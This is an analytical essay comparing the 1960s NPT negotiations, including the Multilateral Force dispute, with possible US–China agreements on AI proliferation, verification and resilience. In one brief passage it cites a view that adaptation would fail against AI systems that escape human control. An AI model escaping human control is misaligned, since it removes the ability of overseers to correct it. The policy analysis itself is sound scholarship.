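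Coe and Vaynman's defenders could reply that parity and disobedient allies are not really competing explanations. In the toy example, Soviet fear of West Germany makes the rival's loss larger than 5. That gives Moscow a stronger reason to want a bargain but does not explain why Washington would agree to one. Parity helps to explain Washington's agreement because it increases the harm an ally's bomb does to its own patron. Nuti and the political scientists may therefore agree that an ally's bomb became more harmful but disagree about why. How much West Germany mattered should show in the negotiations, where the dispute over the Multilateral Force, a planned NATO nuclear fleet, held up agreement.

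After West Germany joined the treaty, the superpowers went on to write export rules together and to act over South Africa in 1977, which they would have had little reason to do if the treaty had been only about West Germany. But Moscow's silence about India suggests that it still chose which new nuclear states to worry about.

Nuti also questions whether only superpowers can stop a determined state, since Israel, a middle-sized power, bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. The Iraqi case is weaker evidence than it looks, because destroying the reactor did not make Iraq give up. Verdier notes that Saddam Hussein responded to the raid with a secret weapons programme that employed seven thousand people and escaped Western inspectors for nearly a decade.

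### What this predicts for AI

If the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to guard their own position, Washington and Beijing would need more than a shared fear of misuse to cooperate on AI. They would also have to dominate the supply of whatever they wanted to control and have leverage over the states that depend on them.

Supply matters because buyers can play sellers off against each other. Eliza Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that a single great power is best able to prevent this, two are less able, and several are least able. Intense rivalry between great powers makes it harder still. Gheorghe counts seven states that acquired the bomb from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990, and one from 1991 to 2014.

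Those numbers fit the theory less well than they seem to. The seven include the United States and the Soviet Union. Without them, a new nuclear state appeared about every six years in the early Cold War and every eight in the later part, when superpower relations had improved. The drop after 1991 is much clearer.

Recent nuclear sales are better evidence that suppliers can set conditions only when they dominate the market. During the Cold War, the superpowers dominated the nuclear industry. Of 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, the United States supplied four, while China and Russia together supplied nineteen, according to Anderson and colleagues. When the United States negotiated a nuclear agreement with Vietnam in 2014, it wanted a binding promise not to enrich uranium. Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions, and the United States settled for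 a statement of intent.

The regime does not seem to need exactly two great powers, though. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) finds that the end of the two-superpower world did not undermine it, contrary to what many people expected. This is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, since a holdout facing a single superpower has no other to turn to for protection. The danger is that a second power will shelter the holdout. By 2022 Iran was selling China more oil than it had in 2017, before the United States reimposed sanctions. A 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes Russia and China as "spoilers" of sanctions that they once supported.

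An AI restriction by either the United States or China would likewise achieve little if the other supplied the same capability. Leverage would also be harder to keep. The United States could put pressure on South Korea because South Korea's reactor needed more fuel and equipment, but someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing further from its developer. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to rely on things that other countries need continuously, such as new chips, access to models that run on a developer's own computers, or trade and military protection.

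It is also unclear whether either government would lose much if its allies had powerful AI. An ally with the bomb could drag its patron into a nuclear war, but an ally with a frontier model might just be a useful partner or customer. In that case, Washington and Beijing would both do better by supplying their allies with AI, and restraint would require an agreement that each could verify.

Other states would probably see any such bargain over AI as a cartel, much as India charged that the NPT discriminated against it. That could undermine the bargain, because in Coe and Vaynman's theory it works only if most states comply willingly. AI has so many peaceful uses that most countries would lose far more by giving it up than they did by giving up the bomb. Many would probably refuse to comply if two rivals tried to keep the best models for themselves. Fewer would refuse if the rivals restricted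 only a narrow set of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and let others have the rest.

The proposals for American and Chinese cooperation mostly concern terrorists and criminals. If the two governments are mainly protecting their lead, we would expect their controls to also restrict capable states that pose no such threat, while exempting their own most advanced work. A deal limited to non-state actors would be better evidence that they were responding to a shared danger.

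## The case that AI cannot be contained as the bomb was

Even a deal limited to keeping AI capabilities from terrorists and criminals might fail. Some critics doubt that anyone can stop an AI capability from spreading, whatever governments agree. Others expect Washington to keep an agreement that Beijing would break. Many people believe both, but the doubts need separate answers.

### Nothing like uranium

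Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make the technical case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They write that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, but was "at least somewhat enforceable" because a bomb needs material that is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, because the core techniques are public, private companies build the models, and a rival state can match the best ones within months.

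Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why that lag is hard to extend. Governments can target the frontier, meaning the best models at the time, or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. The frontier stays expensive because each leading model needs more computing power than the last, but a fixed capability gets cheaper over time. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, and while the first such model may need a world-class computing cluster, a similar one can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

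Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors would only have to watch enrichment plants and large stocks. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

Denial would also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan think that a government serious about denial would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and even limit paid access to capable models. They recall that the US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch later undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is only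 partly reassuring, because encryption mainly protects people, unlike instructions for making a pathogen.

Their last objection is that denial is "brittle". If one breakthrough made models much cheaper to train, a society that had relied on denial would have nothing else ready.

### Defence first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They therefore want resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, to become central to managing AI's risks, and they call it "the most neglected component today". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already presented adaptation as a crucial complement to changing the models themselves.

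The best evidence for this approach comes from software. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human can match. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these tools eventually helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders have better access to their own systems. Companies also paid outsiders to report flaws and got better at patching them. In the early years, though, teenagers brought down major shopping sites and search engines.

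To defend against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on the materials, equipment and practical skill an attacker still needs after getting a model's advice. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

The software precedent carries over poorly to biology, because nobody can protect people overnight the way a company can patch a million computers. Even in software, schools, hospitals and power grids are among the places with the weakest defences. Resilience also requires more of government than denial does, because many agencies and local bodies have to act together. Kapoor and Narayanan admit this, and call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming".

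### Buying time, and what to do with it

One reply to the technical doubt is that denial doesn't have to be permanent. Toner calls the useful period an "adaptation buffer", which begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when it is widely available. Better forecasting starts the buffer earlier, and holding back releases delays its end.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* similarly recommends delaying broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while strengthening defences. It adds that resilience should not excuse risks developers could have prevented. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that restricting access might help in the short run. The dispute is over how long to restrict access and how much coercion to use.

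Suppose, to use invented numbers, that experts foresee a capability six months before the first model has it, and that open-weight models catch up six months after that. Defenders then have 12 months to prepare. If the United States and China agreed to hold back open-weight releases for another year, defenders would have 24. The agreement would make a difference only for defences that take between 12 and 24 months to build, because shorter ones would be ready anyway and longer ones would be late in either case.

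So the case for delay depends on having specific work to do. Toner, who is careful to say she is not an expert in either field, suggests:

- **Against cyberattacks:** helping power companies and other infrastructure operators rework their security, building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack.
- **Against biological attacks:** screening DNA orders, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens.

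There has been one real attempt to use a buffer like this. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations fix their systems first. In a July 2026 Brookings commentary on the US–China talks, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander count 150 participating organisations in 15 countries. None of the founding participants was Chinese, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

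It is less clear that anyone is using the time to prepare for biological threats. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has since committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". The sum is large, but the commitment alone does not show that anyone has built a stockpile or a working screening system.

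Toner also says the buffer would be too short if several threats arrived at once, or if a new technique suddenly made models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

The buffer ends when any developer in any country publishes a good enough model, so neither Washington nor Beijing can extend it for long on its own. Even people who doubt on technical grounds that AI can be contained therefore have a reason to want an agreement between the two countries, though a much more modest one than a lasting ban.

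### The fear that only one side would be bound

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, give two reasons why China would want limits on AI: it is behind, so it gains from slowing everyone else down, and it "intends to cheat". They argue that American law would hold American companies to an agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. In their view, inspectors could not catch this because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. Their paper, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, calls for the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent without any agreement.

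The claim about cheating needs evidence about China, and the paper has little. Dodge and Hochberg write that China takes the benefits of trade agreements but avoids the obligations, and support this with a single footnote to an article on the decline of the American telecoms company Lucent. Their other cases are Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet and Russian violations of arms control treaties. They do not examine whether China has kept its promises about weapons.

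Their remedy also runs into their own objection. They argue that computing time, model weights and engineers are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", then propose that the United States restrict all three. They describe an alleged scheme to divert restricted servers through Singapore, and Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If inspectors could not track these things under an agreement, customs officers would struggle to do it without one. (The authors disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

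R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports the same side with stronger historical examples. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. Japan renounced the agreement in 1934 and built freely, leaving the others with navies they had spent years designing around limits their rival no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The paper recommends continuing to talk to Beijing without signing any agreement.

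The Soviet Union's secret violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is a more worrying precedent for AI than Japan's exit from the naval treaties. Japan left openly, and anyone could see a battleship, but a secret training run would be much more like a secret laboratory.

### McGuire's plan and the Brookings answer

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, shares much of this distrust but thinks the two countries will eventually have to cooperate. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he recalls that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls. He argues that Beijing will not accept or keep serious limits as long as it believes it can catch up.

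McGuire would therefore extend the American lead over China before seeking an agreement. Before the May 2026 summit, he estimated that the lead was eight months and thought that much tighter export controls could increase it to 18 or 24 months. In his view, China might then accept limits on its own development in return for "even modest constraints" on American AI. China would have little leverage over the terms, and would comply for fear that the United States would use its better models to detect cheating.

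MacCarthy and Schonander think this asks too much of the talks. In their Brookings commentary, they propose regular meetings where technical officials would compare ways of testing and safeguarding models. Neither side would make commitments in return for the other's. They rule out a treaty or even shared norms as a goal, and would put off discussing red lines until the two sides have built some trust. They would not press China to restrict open-weight models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold it back.

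MacCarthy and Schonander make McGuire sound more impatient than he is. He wrote that Trump should not seek a safety agreement in Beijing, only the conditions for a later one, and like them, he wants the talks confined to safety. But he sees the talks as preparation for bargaining from strength, while they think the exchange is worth having for its own sake and object to using it to limit Chinese capabilities.

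Neither plan would obviously work. The Brookings approach of comparing notes would do little to delay releases directly, although better safeguards might help once a model is out. McGuire's plan depends on effective export controls. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he acknowledged that Chinese companies could legally train models on American cloud services, and agreed that this loophole was now bigger than the part of the controls the United States enforces.

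McGuire's approach also depends on Beijing accepting second place in AI. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept this permanently and wants Washington to press for a mutual deal instead. The NPT is an awkward precedent for McGuire's approach because Moscow signed it while behind in warheads and remained free to catch up.

### Was Moscow trusted any more?

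The usual reply to doubts that distrustful rivals would cooperate on AI is that Washington did not trust the Soviet Union either when they signed the NPT in 1968. That reply has some merit, because the two governments worked together against proliferation for decades even though the Soviets broke the biological weapons treaty, signed four years after the NPT.

But the NPT required very little trust between the superpowers, because it left both their arsenals unlimited and uninspected. Each mainly had to avoid giving the bomb to other countries, and by then each had its own reasons not to. The treaties that Dodge and Hochberg and the R Street Institute warn about limited what the parties themselves could build. The Soviet precedent therefore offers decent support for a US–China agreement about third parties, but poor support for one that limits the two countries' own AI.

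A rule against publishing dangerous weights falls somewhere in between, because it concerns third parties but would also restrict how Chinese companies compete. It has one advantage over limits on development: a public release is impossible to hide. The other government would know about a breach at once and could retaliate, though it could not undo the release. Secret transfers and careless security would be harder to spot.

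McGuire also argues that American and Soviet negotiators had a "visceral sense of responsibility" from living through the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that Chinese leaders have no comparable experience. He overstates the case when he says that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing substantive before the crisis, since the two countries had worked together to create the IAEA in the 1950s. But the hotline and the partial test ban both followed within a year of the crisis, so it probably mattered. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* doubts that AI will have an equivalent of Trinity, the first nuclear test, to focus attention.

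Private companies complicate the comparison further. In 1968 the two governments owned the weapons they promised not to pass on, whereas Washington and Beijing would have to control companies that profit from spreading their models. That may still be manageable, since China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier.

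In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes an agreement for governments that expect each other to cheat. They would agree in advance on warning signs that would oblige both to slow down. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, so she aims to make cheating likely enough to be detected, and its consequences serious enough, that it isn't worthwhile.

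Suppose cheating is worth 10 to a government, and the penalty for being caught is 30. The government will comply if it thinks the chance of detection is better than one in three. If the chance is only one in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 200, which probably no government could credibly threaten. Compliance therefore depends mainly on detection, and *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) calls the science of verification "nascent". Wagman's agreement would be especially hard to check because it covers development inside laboratories.

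### What would change a doubter's mind

The technical doubt about containment would weaken if dangerous capabilities stopped getting cheaper to develop. If an ability that once needed a giant computing cluster still needed one three years later, denying it to others would look much more practical.

The argument for short delays is easier to test. Researchers could count how many of the flaws a withheld model found were fixed before anyone could download a model able to find them. If hospitals and utilities had fixed most of them, the delay was worthwhile. For biology, researchers could run trials in which novices attempt harmless versions of the laboratory work with and without a model's help. If the model got them through the practical steps, resilience could no longer rely on the difficulty of that work, one of its main barriers, and the case for withholding such models would be stronger.

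McGuire says Beijing would change its behaviour if the American lead grew much larger or an AI crisis were frightening enough. Earlier signs of change could include Beijing sending engineers to the talks, or stopping a leading Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model even though the company would lose customers. In September 2026 China's Foreign Ministry dismissed American calls to slow AI development as "fearmongering", but Singer, in the piece with Leicht, thinks this could change as Chinese companies find serious dangers in their own models.

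Dodge and Hochberg would be harder to persuade. They expect China to join an agreement only if it sees an advantage, so a signature would prove nothing to them. They would find it difficult to explain Chinese restraint that clearly put China at a disadvantage and continued after the United States had stopped watching closely.

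## Did the rivals want the same thing? The negotiations of 1957 to 1968

In the late 1950s, Washington and Moscow objected to different countries getting the bomb, although the shared-danger argument assumes they objected to the same ones. Each was helping its own allies or considering it, and the two took about a decade to agree on a sentence that ruled this out.

### Helping friends

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prohibited the United States from transferring nuclear weapons to any other country, and the Soviet Union also kept its weapons to itself. Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, describes how both policies loosened around the end of the 1950s, when Moscow promised to help China acquire nuclear weapons and Washington considered sharing its own with NATO allies. The Soviet help ended when Moscow and Beijing fell out. Selezneva writes that this happened before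 any tangible transfers. That is true of the bomb itself, but Soviet engineers had already helped China build up its nuclear industry.

The United States was also helping Britain under a 1958 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, which allowed nuclear assistance to countries whose weapons programmes were already advanced. A presidential committee later warned, in the U.S. Department of State's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, that this gave other countries an "implicit encouragement" to reach the same stage, since they could then hope for American help.

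Washington was slow to want a general ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (U.S. Department of State, 2018), a once-secret internal history, traces the first proposal to a Western disarmament package of August 1957. When Ireland took up the idea separately at the United Nations, American officials worried that a ban might interfere with NATO's nuclear arrangements or that the Soviet Union might evade it. The United States reluctantly supported an Irish resolution in 1959 but voted against the next one in 1960, although four of its NATO allies and the Soviet Union voted for it. The General Assembly unanimously approved a third version in 1961.

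This third resolution called for an agreement under which nuclear states would keep control of their weapons and the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire nuclear weapons. Both superpowers voted for it, but they interpreted it differently, so their votes don't show that they had found a common interest. Washington thought the word "control" left it free to station weapons on allied territory and to create the Multilateral Force (MLF). Moscow thought any agreement had to deny West Germany "access" to nuclear weapons, and therefore had to block the MLF.

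### A fleet that looked different from each side

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Europeans began to doubt that the United States would defend them if its own territory was open to attack, and several governments considered building their own nuclear weapons. In December 1960, US Secretary of State Christian Herter proposed the Multilateral Force (MLF). The United States would assign five submarines with Polaris missiles to NATO, and the American president would keep sole control of the missiles through coded locks. Later plans added crews from several countries. American planners hoped that a share in a common force would remove the motive for building national ones, above all in West Germany.

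So American officials saw the fleet as a way to prevent proliferation, while Soviet officials considered it a form of proliferation. In December 1964 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that his country could not rely on locks or technical devices, because these were subordinate to policy. His objection was reasonable, since American plans left room for a "European option", under which a united Europe might one day run the force without an American veto.

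Among the allies, only West Germany strongly supported the fleet. Selezneva quotes the country's defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, calling nuclear weapons the "decisive criterion of sovereignty", though her source is a statement by TASS, the Soviet news agency.

Rusk and Gromyko began negotiating in March 1962 in Geneva, where a new eighteen-nation disarmament committee was opening with the two superpowers as joint chairmen. Rusk suggested that both countries promise not to hand control of nuclear weapons to states without them. Gromyko objected that this would still allow German forces under NATO command to have nuclear weapons. By May 1963 Moscow wanted to ban even "incidental access".

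For the next two years Washington put the fleet ahead of the treaty. In April 1964 President Johnson decided that American negotiators should try to complete the MLF agreement by the end of the year. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) thought the treaty should come first. It argued that if India, Israel or Sweden started to make nuclear weapons while NATO was still debating its fleet, West Germany would feel that having only a share in the fleet made it a second-class power.

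The other departments were not persuaded. State Department officials feared that a promise to Moscow about control of the fleet would damage relations with Bonn without bringing a treaty any closer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want to expand non-proliferation efforts just as the MLF talks were becoming critical.

### China's test and the Gilpatric Committee

China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964. The test made proliferation a more urgent problem, but it did not immediately convince everyone in Washington that more nuclear states would be bad. A committee studying India that month listed helping India build a bomb among its options, before rejecting it.

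On 23 November Johnson's senior advisers on arms control met, and Rusk asked whether the United States should go on opposing proliferation at all. He asked why the United States should be the one that had to use nuclear weapons against China, and suggested that it might sometimes be desirable for Japan and India to have their own. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, doubted that either would ever have a suitable deterrent. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, saw no alternative to the existing policy because any other would mean a loss of American control. Rusk eventually agreed that the policy should continue.

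Two days later Johnson assembled a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, to study the question. The members began with different opinions but unanimously concluded that new nuclear states would threaten American security even if they were friendly, and would reduce American diplomatic and military influence.

They also answered Rusk's suggestion without naming him. They wrote that it might be tempting to accept an Indian or Japanese bomb as a counterweight to China's, but that the spread would not stop there. Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably follow, and it would then be unrealistic to hope that West Germany would hold back.

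The committee was less certain about Moscow, but thought the Soviet Union "probably shares with us a strong interest" in preventing proliferation, because more and more of its neighbours might get the bomb. It wanted Washington to seek a treaty without waiting for a decision on any Atlantic nuclear force. Its members disagreed about the force itself. Some thought only such a force would keep West Germany from wanting its own weapons. Others thought consulting the Germans more on nuclear planning would be enough, and a third group wanted to emphasise German reunification, which a German bomb would make much harder.

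Johnson did not adopt the report when he received it on 21 January 1965. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had told him that Rusk had "real doubts" about its recommendations and that there would be no public discussion for the time being. Johnson ordered that nobody outside a small circle see it without his approval. The source notes in the U.S. Department of State's *Arms Control and Disarmament* add that he never formally issued the committee's draft directive for carrying out its recommendations. Selezneva finds that many elements of the report later guided American policy. Arms Control Wonk's *The Gilpatric Committee Report* (2009) nominates it as the most important government report on nuclear arms to receive so little notice.

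### The rival drafts of 1965

William Foster, the director of ACDA, tried again in April 1965. He warned that the United States might end up with neither a fleet nor a treaty, because its negotiators had to keep defending a fleet that might never exist. He proposed a treaty that would neither explicitly forbid nor allow the transfer of control to groups of states. A week later, Johnson's advisers agreed to tell the Soviets that Washington had such a treaty in mind.

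Foster's idea of not mentioning groups of states was close to the eventual solution, but it took more than a year to prevail. In July the State Department told its NATO mission that the treaty should prohibit transfers only into the "national control" of individual states. ACDA had wanted the message to add that American policy was under review. A State Department official cut that passage without telling ACDA, whose deputy director, Adrian Fisher, protested to Rusk.

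Britain then sped up the negotiations with its own draft treaty, which banned transfers to "any association of States". The American ambassador in London warned that the two allies were on a "collision course". Fisher drafted alternative wording, which Britain rejected, but this wording became the core of the draft that the United States presented at Geneva on 17 August 1965.

Under Fisher's wording, nobody could transfer nuclear weapons, directly or through an alliance, into the national control of a state that had none. Nor could anyone increase the total number of states and organisations with independent power to use nuclear weapons. A NATO fleet under an American veto would break neither rule, since no single ally would control it and it could not act independently. A European fleet without an American veto could also be legal if Britain or France merged its whole nuclear force into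 a united European one, because one independent power would replace another.

Soviet negotiators replied that the draft would allow "no less than a whole multilateral fleet" with hundreds of nuclear missiles. Their own draft, dated 24 September, prohibited any transfer of nuclear weapons to states without them or to groups of states. It also denied those states any part in the "ownership, control or use" of such weapons, and barred transfers to their soldiers, even those under an alliance's command. This would have banned the MLF, but it also threatened existing NATO arrangements.

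### How the MLF ended

By this time few people outside Bonn wanted the fleet. France had been pressing West Germany since October 1964 not to join, and was threatening to leave NATO. Britain had proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force as an alternative. Even the US Defense Department had always thought that NATO had enough deterrent forces without the fleet. A Senate debate early in 1966 made clear that senators would not allow American nuclear weapons to go to such a force.

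Selezneva writes that NATO had stopped seriously discussing the MLF by December 1964, but that the United States did not officially reject it until 1966 and Johnson finally decided to give it up at the beginning of 1967. Washington delayed because openly renouncing the fleet would have offended West Germany, which had refused to consider signing a treaty until the fleet existed. According to an American paper published by the National Security Archive, until the autumn of 1966 Washington "stood foursquare" with Bonn on keeping the option open.

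In 1965 McNamara proposed a substitute, later called the Nuclear Planning Group, in which some allies would discuss nuclear policy but would not handle weapons. The Americans expected Moscow to accept this, but at first Moscow objected to it just as it had to the fleet. George Bunn, one of the American negotiators, told Soviet diplomats that consultation within NATO and the "two-key" arrangements, under which an ally and the United States each had to act before a weapon could be used, were "sacrosanct".

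All this happened as the Vietnam War was getting worse. Historians at the U.S. Department of State write that relations deteriorated in 1965 and then neared a freeze on the Soviet side for much of the next two years. Yet in early 1966 Moscow called the MLF the "principal obstacle" to a treaty and said it could sign one that banned transfers to a multilateral group within an alliance. Bunn took this as an offer to be more flexible about NATO's other nuclear arrangements if the fleet were dropped.

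The Americans were not ready to accept the offer. They revised their draft in March but still treated control as the ability to fire a weapon without a nuclear state's agreement. According to United Nations minutes from Geneva, a critic called this a "restricted and truncated concept" and said the United States had adopted it to suit its NATO policy and satisfy West German claims.

### Rusk, Gromyko and three teacups

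The deadlock began to break in September 1966, when Rusk and Gromyko held talks in New York during the UN General Assembly. The US and Soviet records of the talks agree closely.

On 22 September Rusk said that the real problem was other countries, not the two superpowers. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1966), he described some of them as "seven months pregnant" and said that the superpowers would not need a treaty if only they were involved. Gromyko agreed that they had lost time. He said that India had only timidly raised conditions for joining a treaty a year earlier and was now firmer. But he wanted a direct answer about whether plans for a NATO nuclear fleet still existed. According to the Soviet record, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), Rusk replied that he didn't know either.

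Rusk then asked that his next remark be kept out of the official record, but the Soviet note-taker wrote it down. Rusk said that the United States and NATO had their own reasons for never letting West Germany fire nuclear weapons, whatever Moscow wanted.

Two days later they met over dinner at the Soviet mission. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows Rusk claiming that they already agreed on 99 per cent of the problem. Neither government would give nuclear weapons to a state without them, help one to make them, or let anyone else fire its own weapons. Gromyko said the remaining 1 per cent mattered. Using three teacups to explain, he argued that an American promise not to pass weapons *through* an alliance did not prevent a transfer *to* the alliance, whose members would then share them.

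Diplomats from the two Geneva delegations had brought three possible wordings to the dinner:

- The version that both sides had worked on banned transfers through alliances or groups of states.
- A Soviet version banned transfers to alliances and groups of states.
- A compromise banned transfers "to any recipient whatsoever", without listing recipients.

Foster admitted that the Soviet version was consistent with American law, which the government did not intend to change. His objection was political. According to the Soviet record, he said that accepting it would "rub salt in the wound" because it so openly ruled out a NATO fleet. He preferred the compromise, which covered alliances without mentioning them. Gromyko rejected it, pointing out that it might seem to forbid a country to transfer weapons to itself.

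The two men then moved on to Vietnam. On 10 October, Johnson also received the State Department's *Memorandum for President Johnson*, with separate briefings on non-proliferation and Vietnam.

A working group continued the drafting in private, with Foster, Bunn and Samuel De Palma for the United States and Alexei Roshchin, Roland Timerbaev and Vladimir Shustov for the Soviet Union. According to Selezneva, at the end of September the group had a text that banned transfers to a state without nuclear weapons "either individually or collectively" with other members of an alliance. That was too explicit for the State Department officials who were worried about Germany. Foster warned that the United States would not sign a treaty that explicitly banned NATO's nuclear sharing.

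Gromyko gave way and accepted the phrase "any recipient whatsoever". Both records of the September dinner show Foster arguing for it, and the American record shows Gromyko turning it down, although Selezneva credits Gromyko with proposing it.

Gromyko had some reason to think he was getting what he wanted. In early October the United States decided to co-sponsor a Soviet resolution asking states to do nothing that might hinder a treaty. Gromyko concluded that the Americans were prepared to "bury their plans" for a multilateral force. On 16 October Johnson and McNamara went over a paragraph on non-proliferation by telephone, and the Miller Center's *A Paragraph on Nonproliferation* (1966) preserves the call.

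### What Articles I and II forbid

Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly. It also forbids them to help or encourage states without nuclear weapons to get them. Article II forbids states without nuclear weapons to accept such transfers, acquire these weapons or explosives in any other way, or seek help in making them.

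The ban on transferring nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever" covers even other nuclear-weapon states, so the United States may not hand Britain a finished bomb. But the ban on assistance covers only states without nuclear weapons, so the United States could go on helping Britain design and build its own.

The main versions compare like this:

| Text | Who may not receive nuclear weapons | Was there room for the MLF? |
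|---|---|---|
| American draft, August 1965 | Any single non-nuclear state, directly or through an alliance | Yes |
| Soviet draft, September 1965 | Non-nuclear states, groups of states, and their soldiers under an alliance's command | No |
| Working group's text, September 1966 | Non-nuclear states, alone or together with allies | No |
| The treaty | Any recipient whatsoever | No |

The last three versions all ruled out the fleet, so the argument in the autumn of 1966 was largely about what else they would rule out. That depended on the word "transfer", which applies to nuclear weapons and to control over them, but not to the missiles, aircraft or submarines that carry them. On the American reading, storing a bomb in West Germany under American guard was not a transfer either.

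With the two-key missiles in Britain, for example, the Royal Air Force could turn on the missile, but only the US Air Force could arm the warhead. The British could not use the weapon alone, so the United States had not given them control of it. The Soviet draft of 1965 would have banned a similar arrangement with West Germany, because the Germans would have had a part in the weapon's use. The negotiators later removed the word "access", which the Americans found too broad, and kept the Soviet phrase "control over".

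NATO also planned for some allies to deliver American bombs if war came, and giving them the bombs would certainly be a transfer. The Americans answered that the treaty would no longer restrain anyone by then, since in a war, as Rusk put it, "all bets were off". Rusk told American officials in guidance of 17 October 1966, published by the National Security Archive, that Gromyko agreed with this and had dropped any objection to consultation within NATO.

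Rusk was right about consultation. Gromyko had said at the September dinner that he was not raising it, and that the treaty should state what it prohibited and not what it allowed. Evidence that he agreed about wartime is harder to find. When Rusk raised the subject at the dinner, Gromyko replied only that these were political considerations, and he did not object when Rusk later listed war among the questions they had set aside. He may have been clearer at one of their October meetings.

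Gromyko was just as careful about existing forces. Rusk asked whether the three Polaris submarines the United States had already assigned to NATO would violate the treaty. Gromyko said he did not know and that it was not yet time to discuss existing arrangements.

### Two readings of one text

Washington still had to persuade its allies, while Moscow could decide much more freely. Selezneva calls the result a "double compromise", because the American position was already a compromise with the allies before the Soviets began bargaining over it.

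American officials spent the winter reassuring West Germany. Rusk gave its ambassador a memorandum on the treaty, and Foster explained in another conversation published by the National Security Archive that the treaty would state only what was prohibited. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1967) lists the subjects of a further meeting in January, including NATO's planning group and what would happen if Europe became a federation.

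An American briefing paper of April 1967, the National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), suggests why this was so difficult. West Germany had agreed in 1954 not to make its own nuclear weapons. The treaty required it to renounce all access to them forever and offered nothing in return. Its leaders were reluctant to give up this bargaining chip without some progress towards reunification, which Moscow opposed.

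Washington wrote out its interpretation of Articles I and II as questions and answers, which it also showed to Moscow. According to Selezneva, the Soviet Union replied firmly that no one-sided interpretation would bind it, although it is often said to have accepted this one by keeping silent. The Americans assured Moscow that it would not be bound, and said that they alone were responsible for what they told their allies. Moscow later kept silent in public, and did not make an issue of it when Paul Nitze, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told senators in 1968 that the treaty would not interfere with existing nuclear arrangements in NATO.

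Moscow had its own reasons to avoid the subject. It kept a sizeable nuclear force in Eastern Europe but never gave its allies access to the weapons or a part in the planning. Rusk had hinted at this over dinner, saying that Warsaw Pact countries had received vehicles that could carry nuclear weapons, and that perhaps Gromyko did not want them to hear how much NATO's members were consulted.

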